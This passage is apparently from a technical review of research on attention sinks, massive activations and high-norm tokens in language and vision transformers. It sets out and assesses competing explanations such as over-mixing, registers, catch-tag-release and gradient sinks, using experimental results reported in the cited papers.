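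Súkeník and colleagues prove a version of this for general matrices, then measure which case is more common in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-2. In most heads, more even attention made the tokens more alike. This result is better evidence for over-mixing than the Gemma experiment because it uses the trained weights without removing a token that the model needs.

A head can also avoid mixing if each token attends to itself. Such heads are common in trained models, and they work like a small feed-forward block, since each token's update depends only on its own vector. Súkeník and colleagues calculate how large the weights must be to produce each pattern, and find that sinks need smaller weights under a wide range of conditions. Training usually penalizes large weights, so it would favor sinks. Limiting mixing may therefore explain why heads avoid attending to many tokens,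 but we need something like this argument about weight size to explain why they use a shared sink rather than having each token attend to itself.

### Massive activations and the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, extend the over-mixing view to massive activations. They propose that language models process text in three stages:

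- **Mixing**, in roughly the first 20% of layers. Heads spread their attention widely and collect context.
- **Compression**, from about 20% to 85% of the depth. BOS has massive activations, many heads use it as a sink, and little mixing takes place.
- **Refinement**, in the remaining layers. The other tokens' vectors grow until BOS no longer dominates, and many heads attend to a specific position, such as the current token or the one before it.

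They measured mixing by how widely heads spread their attention. This score fell from 0.7–0.75 in the first few layers to 0.3–0.4 afterwards. The massive activations began at the same layer for every text, for example layer 5 in Pythia-410M. In three Pythia models, massive activations, sinks and compression appeared together around training step 1,000 of 143,000.

"Compression" here means low entropy in the matrix *X* that contains all the tokens' vectors at one layer. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of *X* measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions, with σ₁ the largest. If *pⱼ* is σ*ⱼ*² divided by the sum of all the squares, the entropy is

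*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

It is zero when all the vectors lie along one line. Let *M* be the squared length of the BOS vector, *R* the sum of the squared lengths of the other vectors, and *α* a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with BOS. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

σ₁² ≥ *M* + *αR*, and therefore *p*₁ ≥ (*M* + *αR*) / (*M* + *R*)

The proof uses the fact that σ₁² is the largest total we can get by projecting every vector onto a single direction and adding up the squares. Choosing the direction of BOS gives *M* + *αR*, so σ₁² is at least that large. For example, if BOS has length 1,000 and 1,000 other tokens have length 10, then *M* is 1,000,000 and *R* is 100,000. Even with *α* = 0, *p*₁ is at least 0.909, so the entropy must be low.

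This fits the measurements well. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and a weaker correlation, 0.58, with changes in the sink ratio one layer later.

But the bound in the example holds even if the other 1,000 vectors point in different directions. Low entropy shows that one vector is very long, but it is little evidence about whether the other tokens have become more alike or lost information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have separate evidence that the middle layers are special. Simple classifiers did best on vectors from 25% to 75% of the depth, while next-token prediction kept improving until the end. These results are compatible with the three stages, but don't show that massive activations cause the difference.

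They also removed the first feed-forward block's update to BOS in LLaMA3-8B, which prevented the massive activations. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink ratio fell from 85–100% to zero. In some other models, sinks persisted even though entropy rose.

This experiment tests whether massive activations produce sinks and low entropy, but not whether sinks prevent over-mixing. If sinks do prevent it, removing them should make the ordinary tokens more alike. We can't check this from the entropy of the whole matrix, because that rises once BOS stops dominating.

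### Sinks as a bias toward nearby text

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues propose that the sink has a narrower purpose, which is to help sink heads ignore distant text. They found that these heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, apart from the sink itself.

A sink can do this by setting a threshold, so that a token gets much weight only if its score is close to the sink's or higher. Taking weight away from distant tokens is not enough, because under softmax the sink reduces the weights of near and distant tokens by the same factor. Suppose that a head has 4,000 distant tokens with a score of 0 and a sink with a score of 12. The distant tokens then share about 2% of the weight, instead of all of it. If there is also a relevant nearby token with a score of 14, that token gets about 88%. The head therefore attends mostly to the relevant nearby token when there is one,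 and otherwise adds almost nothing.

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on short contexts by training 7-billion-parameter models with the loss computed only at certain positions. For example, one model's loss included only positions 1,024 to 4,096, so predictions with less preceding text did not count towards it.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
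|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The sink ratio fell from 46% to between 1% and 13% when the loss left out short contexts, although the massive activations grew. Sun and colleagues conclude that most sinks form because they help with predictions from short contexts.

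This is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing view, which predicts that sinks matter most in long contexts. The maximum length also made little difference here, with sink ratios of 42% at 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. Barbero and colleagues found a strong effect of length, but their models were far smaller and trained on 5 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. In their runs, sinks also generally formed faster with longer texts. Length may therefore mainly affect how quickly sinks appear, in which case models trained for longer would show a smaller difference.

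The explanation based on nearby text is also uncertain. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, compared four small models that differed only in how they combined information across tokens and layers. Sink strength and the models' bias toward certain positions varied independently. If sinks were the main source of a preference for recent text, we would expect the two to change together.

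### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, deny that sinks are an architectural artifact. They argue that attention compares vectors by their angles, and that a model needs fixed points to keep these comparisons consistent, much as a map needs an origin. In their account, sinks provide these points. They distinguish three types:

- **Centralized**, in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma. A single token at the start typically receives 30% to 40% of the attention.
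- **Distributed**, in Qwen2.5 and Phi-2. Several tokens, including commas, typically receive 10% to 15% each.
- **Bidirectional**, in BERT and the related XLM-RoBERTa. The tokens at the beginning and end of the text both serve as reference points, and attention shifts from one to the other with depth.

They attribute these types to softmax, which favors concentrated attention, and to how each model encodes position. For example, standard RoPE rotates the first token by an angle of zero, which they think makes it a convenient origin. But adding the same angle to every position would leave all attention scores unchanged, so an angle of zero has no special status. Kiya and colleagues also found that the first token remained a sink when they gave its key another position's rotation.

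Most of the evidence comes from measurements on sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. Ruscio and colleagues treated attention maps as networks of connected tokens and measured their shape. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the maps are star-shaped and have no loops, whereas XLM-RoBERTa's early layers average about 20 loops. This confirms that the models distribute attention differently, but any map in which most tokens attend to one token is star-shaped, whether that token is an origin or only receives unneeded attention.

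They also deleted the sinks from the attention maps and measured how much the distributions changed. A large change is inevitable when the deleted tokens held most of the weight. A more direct test would remove the sink while the model runs and check whether the model still represents how other tokens relate to each other.

The distributed type is the least convincing. The paper that proposes it reports an average of 1.23 reference tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.00 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Sun and colleagues found that nearly any token develops massive activations when it comes first in Qwen2.5-7B, much as in LLaMA models. The first token therefore seems to have a special role in both.

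In their conference slides, Ruscio and colleagues state that reference points emerge within the first eight training steps. But in the four Pythia models they tested, the share of attention going to sinks rose by only 0.0001 to 0.0013 over those steps. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who also studied Pythia models, saw sinks emerge around step 1,000.

Other research supports a weaker version of the idea, that sink tokens occupy a stable and distinctive place in the model's vector space. Súkeník and colleagues found that in the middle layers of three models, the BOS vector never had a positive cosine similarity with any other token's vector. Su and colleagues' KeyDiff method uses the unusual direction of sink keys to decide which tokens to keep in the KV cache. However, a token that serves only as a no-op also needs a distinctive place, since its key must be easy for queries to match.

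Ruscio and colleagues also derive sinks from softmax and position encoding, so by their account a different architecture might not have sinks. Their argument is better understood as a claim that sinks have a function in the trained model.

### Models without sinks

The main objection to all these views is that some models without strong sinks predict text as well as models with them. Gated attention, for example, nearly eliminates sinks with little or no effect on perplexity. If sinks were necessary to keep tokens distinct, these models should predict text less well.

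Defenders can reply that the gate replaces the sink, because it can reduce a head's output directly and the head no longer needs a token with a small value vector. Sun and colleagues found that sinks disappeared only when the gate for each head or channel depended on the current token's vector. A gate with fixed settings left most sinks in place, which suggests that the model needs to reduce a head's output in some situations but not in others.

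Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared the output of attention before and after such a gate in a Qwen model with 1 billion parameters. Before the gate, a few patterns shared by many tokens accounted for much of the variation, and the strongest often matched the pattern of attention to sink tokens. The gate weakened these patterns more than others. After adjustment for overall scale, the patterns most closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their variation, while the least aligned kept 94.5%.

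This supports the reply, because the gate makes the tokens' updates less uniform instead of shrinking them all equally. But Kim and colleagues compare two points within one gated model, so they don't show that its tokens would become too similar without the gate.

The reply also does not cover the models that Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts. These models have no gate and few sinks, yet three of the four match or slightly improve on the standard model's perplexity. Perhaps their heads avoid mixing in another way, such as by having tokens attend to themselves, or over-mixing may be less of a problem in trained models than the theory suggests. Measuring how similar the ordinary tokens become in these models, excluding the first token, would help decide between these explanations.

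## The view that sink tokens store information

Research on image models led to the idea that a model uses some tokens to store information about the whole input. This is nearly the opposite of the no-op and over-mixing views, which both treat a sink as a token that contributes little. A related idea about language models is that sinks mark groups of tokens, and later layers use the marks.

### High-norm patches in DINOv2

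A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. The model turns each patch's pixels into a vector and adds a position vector. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. There is no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

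*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) starts from a puzzle about DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. The attention maps of its predecessor, DINO, followed the outlines of objects, and a method called LOST could find objects from DINO's internal vectors without further training. DINOv2 did well at tasks such as estimating depth, but LOST performed poorly with it. DINOv2's attention maps also had isolated bright spots, often in the background.

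The spots were patches whose output vectors had very large norms. In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, or about six patches in a 256-patch image. The norms formed two separate groups, so a cutoff of 150 worked well for this model, though other models need a different one.

High-norm patches mostly occurred in uniform areas. Before the first layer, their vectors were already unusually similar to those of their four neighbors. They were also more common near the edges, where photographs tend to show background. Part of the pattern came from the original training code, which resized the grid of position vectors without smoothing. This produced vertical stripes in the map of where high-norm patches occurred, and the stripes disappeared when Darcet and colleagues added smoothing.

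High-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of the six DINOv2 sizes examined, only the three largest had them.

### What the high-norm patches contain

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what these patches contain. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from another model's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property in an easily readable form. For the classification probes, they used a single randomly chosen token to represent the whole image.

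| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Patch's pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Image class (ImageNet), accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car type, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm patches had lost much of the information about their own position and pixels. But a single one was enough to identify the type of aircraft in an image 79% of the time, so it must have contained information from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to "store, process and retrieve global information".

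The probes support the claim that the model stores information in high-norm patches, but they can't show that the model retrieves it, because a probe can detect information whether or not later layers use it. The class token also did better than high-norm patches on 12 of the 14 classification datasets, so much of what these patches contain may be redundant.

### Registers

If the model reuses patches because it lacks space for internal work, adding extra tokens should make the reuse unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues added tokens called registers, which had learned starting vectors and no image content, and discarded them at the output. Adding four registers increased computation by less than 2%. Earlier researchers had added similar memory tokens to translation models.

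"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of model trained with and without registers. DINOv2 learns without labels, OpenCLIP learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III learns from labeled images. With registers, none of the three had high-norm patches, and a single register was enough to clear the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. In DINOv2, the high-norm vectors occurred at the registers instead.

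The table gives scores without and with registers. Higher is better.

| Model | Classification (ImageNet) | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Object discovery with LOST (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Object discovery improved greatly in two of the models, although DINOv2 still scored below the 61.9 reported for the original DINO. The other scores changed little. Patches that lose their local detail therefore seriously harm a method that compares patches with each other, but hardly affect classification.

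The register seems to take over the role of the high-norm patches. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on high-norm patches identified aircraft with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. Ordinary patches scored about 15% in both models.

But the success of registers does not show that the model needed storage, because the no-op view also predicts that an extra token will replace the old sinks. In the language models that Gu and colleagues trained, an extra key with its value fixed at zero replaced the old sinks, even though it could not store anything.

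OpenCLIP gives some support to the no-op view. Without registers, its high-norm patches stood out clearly in maps of its keys and queries, but not in maps of its values, the features LOST used for this model. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the value matrix filters out the directions that give these vectors their high norm. The components in those directions would then attract attention without reaching other tokens. The patches' global content might still reach them, since it could lie in other directions.

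### Moving the outliers to an untrained token

Adding registers used to require training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add one to a model that is already trained. The method also gave the researchers more control over the high-norm tokens.

In a base-size OpenCLIP model tested on 1,000 images, the long vectors appeared after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at the affected patches. Attention from the class token to these patches rose right afterwards. The first token in LLaMA2-7B develops its massive activations in a similar way, through very few neurons in one feed-forward block.

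Jiang and colleagues found such neurons automatically by averaging every neuron's activation at high-norm patches over many images and picking the neurons with the highest averages. They called these register neurons and used ten of them in OpenCLIP. They moved the high norm to another token by copying each register neuron's highest activation in the image to that token and setting the neuron to zero at all other tokens. A randomly chosen patch then developed a high norm and drew the class token's attention. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

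They then added an extra token that started as a vector of zeros and moved the high norm there. In the large version of DINOv2, the object discovery score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. The segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. In OpenCLIP, object discovery hardly changed.

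The extra token also acquired global information about the image. A probe on it identified the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches, compared with 73.3% for a probe on a central patch. The extra token started with no image content and was not trained. A token therefore seems to collect global information because the register neurons have made it an outlier, whatever it contained before.

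That leaves open whether the model needs the information. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's zero-shot image classification accuracy fell by about 20%, so the high-norm tokens have a function in the trained model. But Jiang and colleagues add that an attention bias can replace these tokens. If the bias is the same for every image, it can't store information about a particular one, and the tokens' function must lie in how they affect attention.

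An experiment with LLaVA-Llama-3-8B supports the same conclusion. This system passes the output of an image model to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Jiang and colleagues moved the high norm into an extra token and did not pass that token to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, so the language model did not need the global content of the high-norm patches, at least for these tasks.

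The evidence that high-norm patches lose their local detail is stronger. CLIP models often misclassify an object that has a different object's name written on it. Jiang and colleagues moved the high norm onto the patches that contained the writing. The share of images that fooled the model fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing with its average color (7.6%). The model therefore lost the content of those patches instead of moving it to other tokens.

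### Five claims tested on more models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) checked five claims from the original registers paper on a wider range of models.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Artifacts in attention maps are high-norm tokens | True of the largest DINOv2, but not in general |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | Confirmed, but many small models have them too |
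| They occur where neighboring patches are similar | Confirmed for standard vision transformers with clear outliers |
| They hold little local and much global information | Confirmed for the largest DINOv2, mixed elsewhere |
| Registers remove the artifacts without loss | Confirmed, but only tested on DINOv2 |

In DINOv2-Large, the second-largest DINOv2 model, some patches dominate the attention map although their output vectors don't have unusually high norms. High attention and high norm therefore don't always coincide in image models, so the terms for them aren't interchangeable.

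Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in the small DeiT-III and base OpenCLIP models, and the norms in base OpenCLIP were at least as extreme as those in a much larger version. They found no clear outliers in DINO or the two smallest DINOv2 models they tested. These results are a limited correction to the original claim about size, because Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, and the size threshold they found applied to DINOv2.

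The reassessment probed the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, even in models where these tokens don't form a separate group. The smallest DINOv2 has no such group, so it serves as a control. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of probes that use a single patch.

| Model | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
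| DeiT-III, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small (control) | 55.6% | 57.0% |

High-norm patches clearly contain more global information in the three models that have them, and the control shows almost no difference.

The loss of local information is less consistent. High-norm patches gave worse pixel reconstructions than ordinary patches in all four models. In the largest DINOv2, position was also far harder to predict from them, with 7.6% accuracy compared with 45.5% for ordinary patches. But in the base OpenCLIP, accuracy was slightly higher for high-norm patches (8.2% against 6.8%), although the average distance from the correct position was larger. In DeiT-III, accuracy was slightly lower for high-norm patches and the average distance was smaller. Baxevanakis and colleagues nevertheless describe OpenCLIP and DeiT-III as following the DINOv2 pattern.

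Ordinary patches in these two models contain little information about position, so little can be lost. DINOv2 is different because its training includes predicting the content of hidden patches, which encourages the model to keep local detail in ordinary patches. The sharp contrast that Darcet and colleagues found therefore depends partly on how DINOv2 was trained.

The pattern also changes in hierarchical models, which restrict attention to windows or merge patches into a coarser grid. In PVT, which merges patches, high-norm tokens predicted the image class less accurately than ordinary ones (63.5% against 69.3%), but a probe predicted their position with 100% accuracy. That score would be easy to get if the high-norm token always occupied the same position. In Swin, which uses windows, high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones at classification and pixel reconstruction.

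Finally, registers added little to the information in the class token and the patches. In the base DINOv2 with registers, a classifier that used the class token and the average of the patches reached 85.07% accuracy, compared with 84.92% when it also used the registers. In the large version, adding the registers raised accuracy from 86.62% to 86.74%. Registers hold global information, but the class token and the patches seem to hold most of it too.

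### Different sinks in different image models

A researcher's blog post, *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, argues that image models have several unrelated kinds of sink. It divides the attention the strongest sink receives by the attention the median token receives.

In DINOv2, this ratio reached 292, and the sinks were always the same four patches in the top left corner. Swapping the position vectors of corner and center patches moved the sinks to the center. SigLIP, which matches images and text and has no class token, also had four fixed sinks in a corner, with a ratio of 353. In CLIP, the class token was the main sink, but some patches briefly overtook it in the middle layers, and which patches did so varied with the image. DiT, which generates images, had almost no sinks, with a ratio of at most 3.7.

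If the sinks always occupy the same corner, similarity between neighboring patches can't determine which patches become sinks. But we should be careful with the DINOv2 result, because the post reports that the norms of the four patches grow 48-fold in the base-size model, whereas neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm patches at that size. The post doesn't address this discrepancy. Still, the stripes that Darcet and colleagues traced to resized position vectors make it plausible that position has some influence.

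The blog's author also set two, four and eight of CLIP's middle-layer sink patches to zero. Accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% without this change, which suggests that these patches have no function. Jiang and colleagues saw a clear drop in a related model, but they removed the activations that create high-norm tokens. The blog's author removed only a few patches and left the class token as a sink.

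*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) trained probes on the average of an image's sink tokens in CLIP and SigLIP, and on the average of five other tokens chosen at random. The probes trained on sinks were 20 to 30 points better at identifying the type of object and the lighting. So even SigLIP's sinks, which according to the blog post are always in the same position, seem to contain information about the image.

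Other sinks store very little information. *RefAM* (2025) studied how a model links a written description to part of an image, and found that 77% of the sinks were stop words, such as "the". Removing the sinks did not reduce performance. About 10% of the sinks were color words, where a sink could do harm by suppressing a useful clue.

### Catch, tag, release

In a language model, the causal mask keeps the first token from storing information about the rest of the text, but a later sink, such as a period, can collect information from the tokens before it. The first token could still affect what other tokens contain, since every token that attends to it receives some of its value vector.

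Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that language models use sinks in this way. They call the mechanism "catch, tag, release":

1. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens.
2. The head adds the sink's value to each of them, which gives them a shared tag.
3. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, and later layers use the tag to find them.

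Zhang and colleagues looked for these steps in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and later tokens attended to one or the other. When they plotted the head's output along the directions in which it varied most, the tokens grouped by which sink they had attended to. Similar groups were still visible at layer 17. This shows that the tags persist, but not that any later layer uses them.

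To test whether the tags matter, Zhang and colleagues compressed the model by 50% with three methods. All three set many weights to zero, but OATS also keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix, which acts along only a few directions. They believe that this part creates the sinks. When they removed it from the attention matrices of layer 2, the sinks in the head they examined disappeared. A sink in layer 36 also survived compression with OATS but not with Wanda or SparseGPT, which don't keep a low-rank part.

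The team then tested the compressed models on multiple-choice questions, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. The three models did about equally well without examples. As the number of examples grew, the OATS model began to outperform the other two, while the SparseGPT model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that tags help a model tell one example from the next. That is possible, but the compression methods change the whole network, so something other than its sinks may have helped the OATS model.

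### A small model that uses a tag

Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer attention model that needs a tag. Its input is a list of numbers with a separator partway through, and it has to output the average of the numbers after the separator. Each number *x* starts as the vector (*x*, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −*s*), where *s* is large.

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For a number *x* after the separator, the score with the separator is *s*, and the score with another number *y* is *xy* + 1. When *s* is large enough, nearly all the weight goes to the separator, which becomes a sink for every token after it. Numbers before the separator are unaffected because they can't attend to it.

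The value matrix discards the first entry of each vector and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value is (0, *s*). The residual stream adds this value to what was there before:

- A number after the separator becomes approximately (*x*, *s* − 1).
- A number before the separator becomes (*x*, 0).
- The separator, which attends to itself, becomes approximately (0, 0).

Only the numbers after the separator now have a large second entry, which serves as a tag. In the second layer, the last token gives the tagged numbers a high score, so it attends almost equally to all of them and very little to the rest. It then averages their first entries. As *s* grows, the output approaches the correct answer.

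According to the paper's abstract, tasks like this "necessitate" the mechanism, but the theorem proves only that the mechanism is sufficient, by showing that a particular choice of weights works. Ran-Milo proved that a sink is necessary for a similar averaging task, but that sink adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it. The sink in Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, has one of the largest values in the sequence.

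The final version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, presents a minimal problem in which training produces the mechanism. In its probing experiments, the tags carried meaningful information, such as whether a statement was true. In reasoning models, the mechanism involved more heads and explained more of the variation between token vectors.

### How a constant sink can carry information

These probe results can be consistent with the finding that massive activations barely change from one text to another. A tag can be the same in every text and still carry information, as long as only some tokens receive it. In the averaging model, the separator's value never changes, and the information lies in which numbers have the tag.

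The same holds for a head with two sinks. Suppose their values are always (1, 0) and (0, 1). A token that puts 90% of its weight on one sink and 10% on the other receives either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), depending on which sink gets the 90%. Later layers can distinguish these two groups of tokens, although neither sink contains anything about the text. To find the information that separates the groups, we would have to examine the tokens that attend to the sinks.

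A sink's own vector can also vary between inputs in the channels without massive activations. Normalization makes these differences tiny, but a linear probe can give them large weights. The probe could therefore classify inputs accurately even if the sink's direction is almost the same for all of them. It is much less certain whether the model's later layers are equally sensitive to these differences.

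The result about true statements is compatible with both explanations. A sink at the end of a statement might itself contain information about whether the statement is true, or tokens might attend to different sinks after true and false statements. Comparing the sink's value vector across true and false statements would help tell the two explanations apart.

Sinks may also differ in what they do. Zhang and colleagues accept that the first token may work as a constant bias or a no-op, but apply their own explanation to sinks that appear later and depend on the text. They argue that the no-op view does not explain these later sinks well, because a head with nothing to add should need only one sink.

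*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced both kinds of sink in small models. In one task, the model had to suppress the attention update at certain tokens, and the sink became stronger as the desired update got closer to zero. In another, one token had to broadcast a substantial update to the others. This token also attracted concentrated attention, so the two kinds of sink can look alike in an attention map. Su and colleagues' definition requires a sink to contribute little, so the broadcasting token might not count as one. Part of the disagreement about whether sinks store information is therefore about what counts as a sink.

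The length of the value vector is a better guide to a sink's role than attention alone, because only a no-op needs a value close to zero. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false output from how strongly a model attends to its sinks. Although the classifier received only attention weights, it relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors. At least some sinks therefore do more than absorb unneeded attention, though the result does not show what they pass on.

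## Do massive activations cause sinks?

In LLaMA models, a feed-forward block gives the first token massive activations, and heads in later layers attend to that token. This order suggests that massive activations cause sinks. Some researchers agree, but others argue that sinks cause massive activations during training, that each can occur without the other, or that the two together limit mixing between tokens.

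These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the question can mean three different things:

- What produces a sink in a finished model? To find out, we can change the massive activations in a trained model and check whether its sinks disappear.
- Why does training produce these patterns? Experiments on finished models can't answer this, so we have to change the training.
- Can either pattern exist without the other? A single model with only one of them shows that it can.

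### Removing massive activations from finished models

Shi, Wang and colleagues argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations cause sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's massive activations appear in layer 7, and strong sinks follow in layer 8. From layer 7 on, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction in every text, so its key is nearly constant. They conclude that sinks result from how little these vary, rather than being "an artifact of the softmax operation".

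In every layer after the seventh, they zeroed the channels of the first token's input to attention that had the largest learned gain in RMSNorm. This weakened the sink but didn't remove it. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10% of the channels raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%, while zeroing all the channels lowered it to 37.9%.

The experiment supports the claim that the first token's vector sustains the sink in a trained model. It does not rule out softmax as the sink's origin, because every model in the comparison used softmax. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, since the sigmoid models they trained had almost no sinks and no massive activations.

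Shi and colleagues also saw a sink in layer 7 itself, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. They attribute this early sink to a fixed direction that the first token's vector already has. If that is right, part of the sink precedes the massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found stronger evidence that massive activations cause sinks. When they removed one feed-forward update to BOS in LLaMA3-8B, the sinks disappeared, and the BOS vector went from more than 100 times as long as other tokens' vectors to at most twice as long. But the update also contains values in ordinary channels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the massive activations.

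*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) ran a more selective test on three models, holding the three most extreme channels at zero or at their median throughout the network. In LLaMA3-8B, average attention to BOS fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, and the freed attention spread over many tokens. The average stayed at about 55% in GPT-2 and rose from 64% to 71% in Pythia-410M.

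All three models became much worse at predicting text, so GPT-2 and Pythia depend on these channels for something other than their sinks. The paper suggests that models with RMSNorm rely on a few channels to create sinks, while models with LayerNorm create them in other ways. But the three models also differ in other respects, and the test used only eight texts.

The same paper found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in LLaMA. The order is poor evidence that massive activations cause the sink, because in GPT-2 they appear first but the sink remains without them.

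The GPT-2 result seems to contradict the earlier experiment by Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which zeroing the key weights for the same three channels lowered attention to the first token by about a third. Normalization may explain the difference. Changing only the key weights leaves the large values in the residual stream, so normalization still shrinks the rest of the vector. Once the values themselves are removed, the rest of the vector is no longer shrunk this way, and it may contain enough information about the first position to sustain a sink.

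McClendon and colleagues report a similar result for Pythia. When they removed the same three channels from a checkpoint partway through training, the share of attention going to the sink fell by only 0.08. Removing one channel at a time lowered it by at most 0.015.

### How sinks concentrate gradients

Creating a constant key does little to explain why massive activations become so large, because normalization cancels nearly all the effect of further growth. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for an explanation in the training gradients.

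Attention passes gradients back along the same links that carry values forward. Let *gₜ* be the gradient at a head's result for token *t*, and *A*(*t*, *s*) the weight that token *t* puts on token *s*. In a text of *T* tokens, the gradient at the value of token *s* is

*A*(*s*, *s*)*g*ₛ + *A*(*s*+1, *s*)*g*ₛ₊₁ + … + *A*(*T*, *s*)*g*_T

A token that receives attention from many later tokens also collects their gradients. Suppose 1,000 tokens each put an attention weight of 0.9 on the first token. If their gradients are identical, the gradient at the first token's value is 900 times as large as one of them. If their gradients have equal length but unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the sum is about 28 times as large.

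Chen and colleagues call a token with such a concentration a gradient sink. They compared the first token's gradient with the average over the next 31 tokens, at the normalized input of each attention block. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times larger in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller models of their own. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. None came through the query, because the first token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect.

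RMSNorm weakens this gradient on its way back to the residual stream. If rms(*h*) is the root mean square of the token's channels and *γ* is the largest learned gain, then

gradient at the input ≤ *γ* × gradient at the output / rms(*h*)

Making a vector 100 times longer therefore lowers this limit by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across an attention block, even where the gradient inside the block was extreme. They conclude that training produces massive activations in response to the gradients that sinks concentrate.

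The formula shows that massive activations would weaken these gradients, but not that training would produce massive activations for that reason. Gradient descent updates the weights to lower the loss, not to shrink the gradients at one token, so the argument depends on an experiment.

### Weakening the gradients directly

If massive activations grow because they weaken gradients, they should grow less when something else does the job. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which replaces each value vector *v* with

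*v* × ‖*v*‖² / (‖*v*‖² + *C*)

*C* is a learned number for each head. Long values pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink along with their gradients. For example, if ‖*v*‖² is *C*/9, the value shrinks to a tenth of its length, and its gradient shrinks to 28% along *v* and to 10% perpendicular to it. V-scale doesn't change the formula for attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys.

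They trained models with 0.3 and 1 billion parameters. In the smaller model, V-scale lowered the ratio of the first token's gradient to the average from about 40 to 5.6. In both models, the sinks remained strong while the first token's vector became much shorter. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks shrank the most, although V-scale does not act on them directly.

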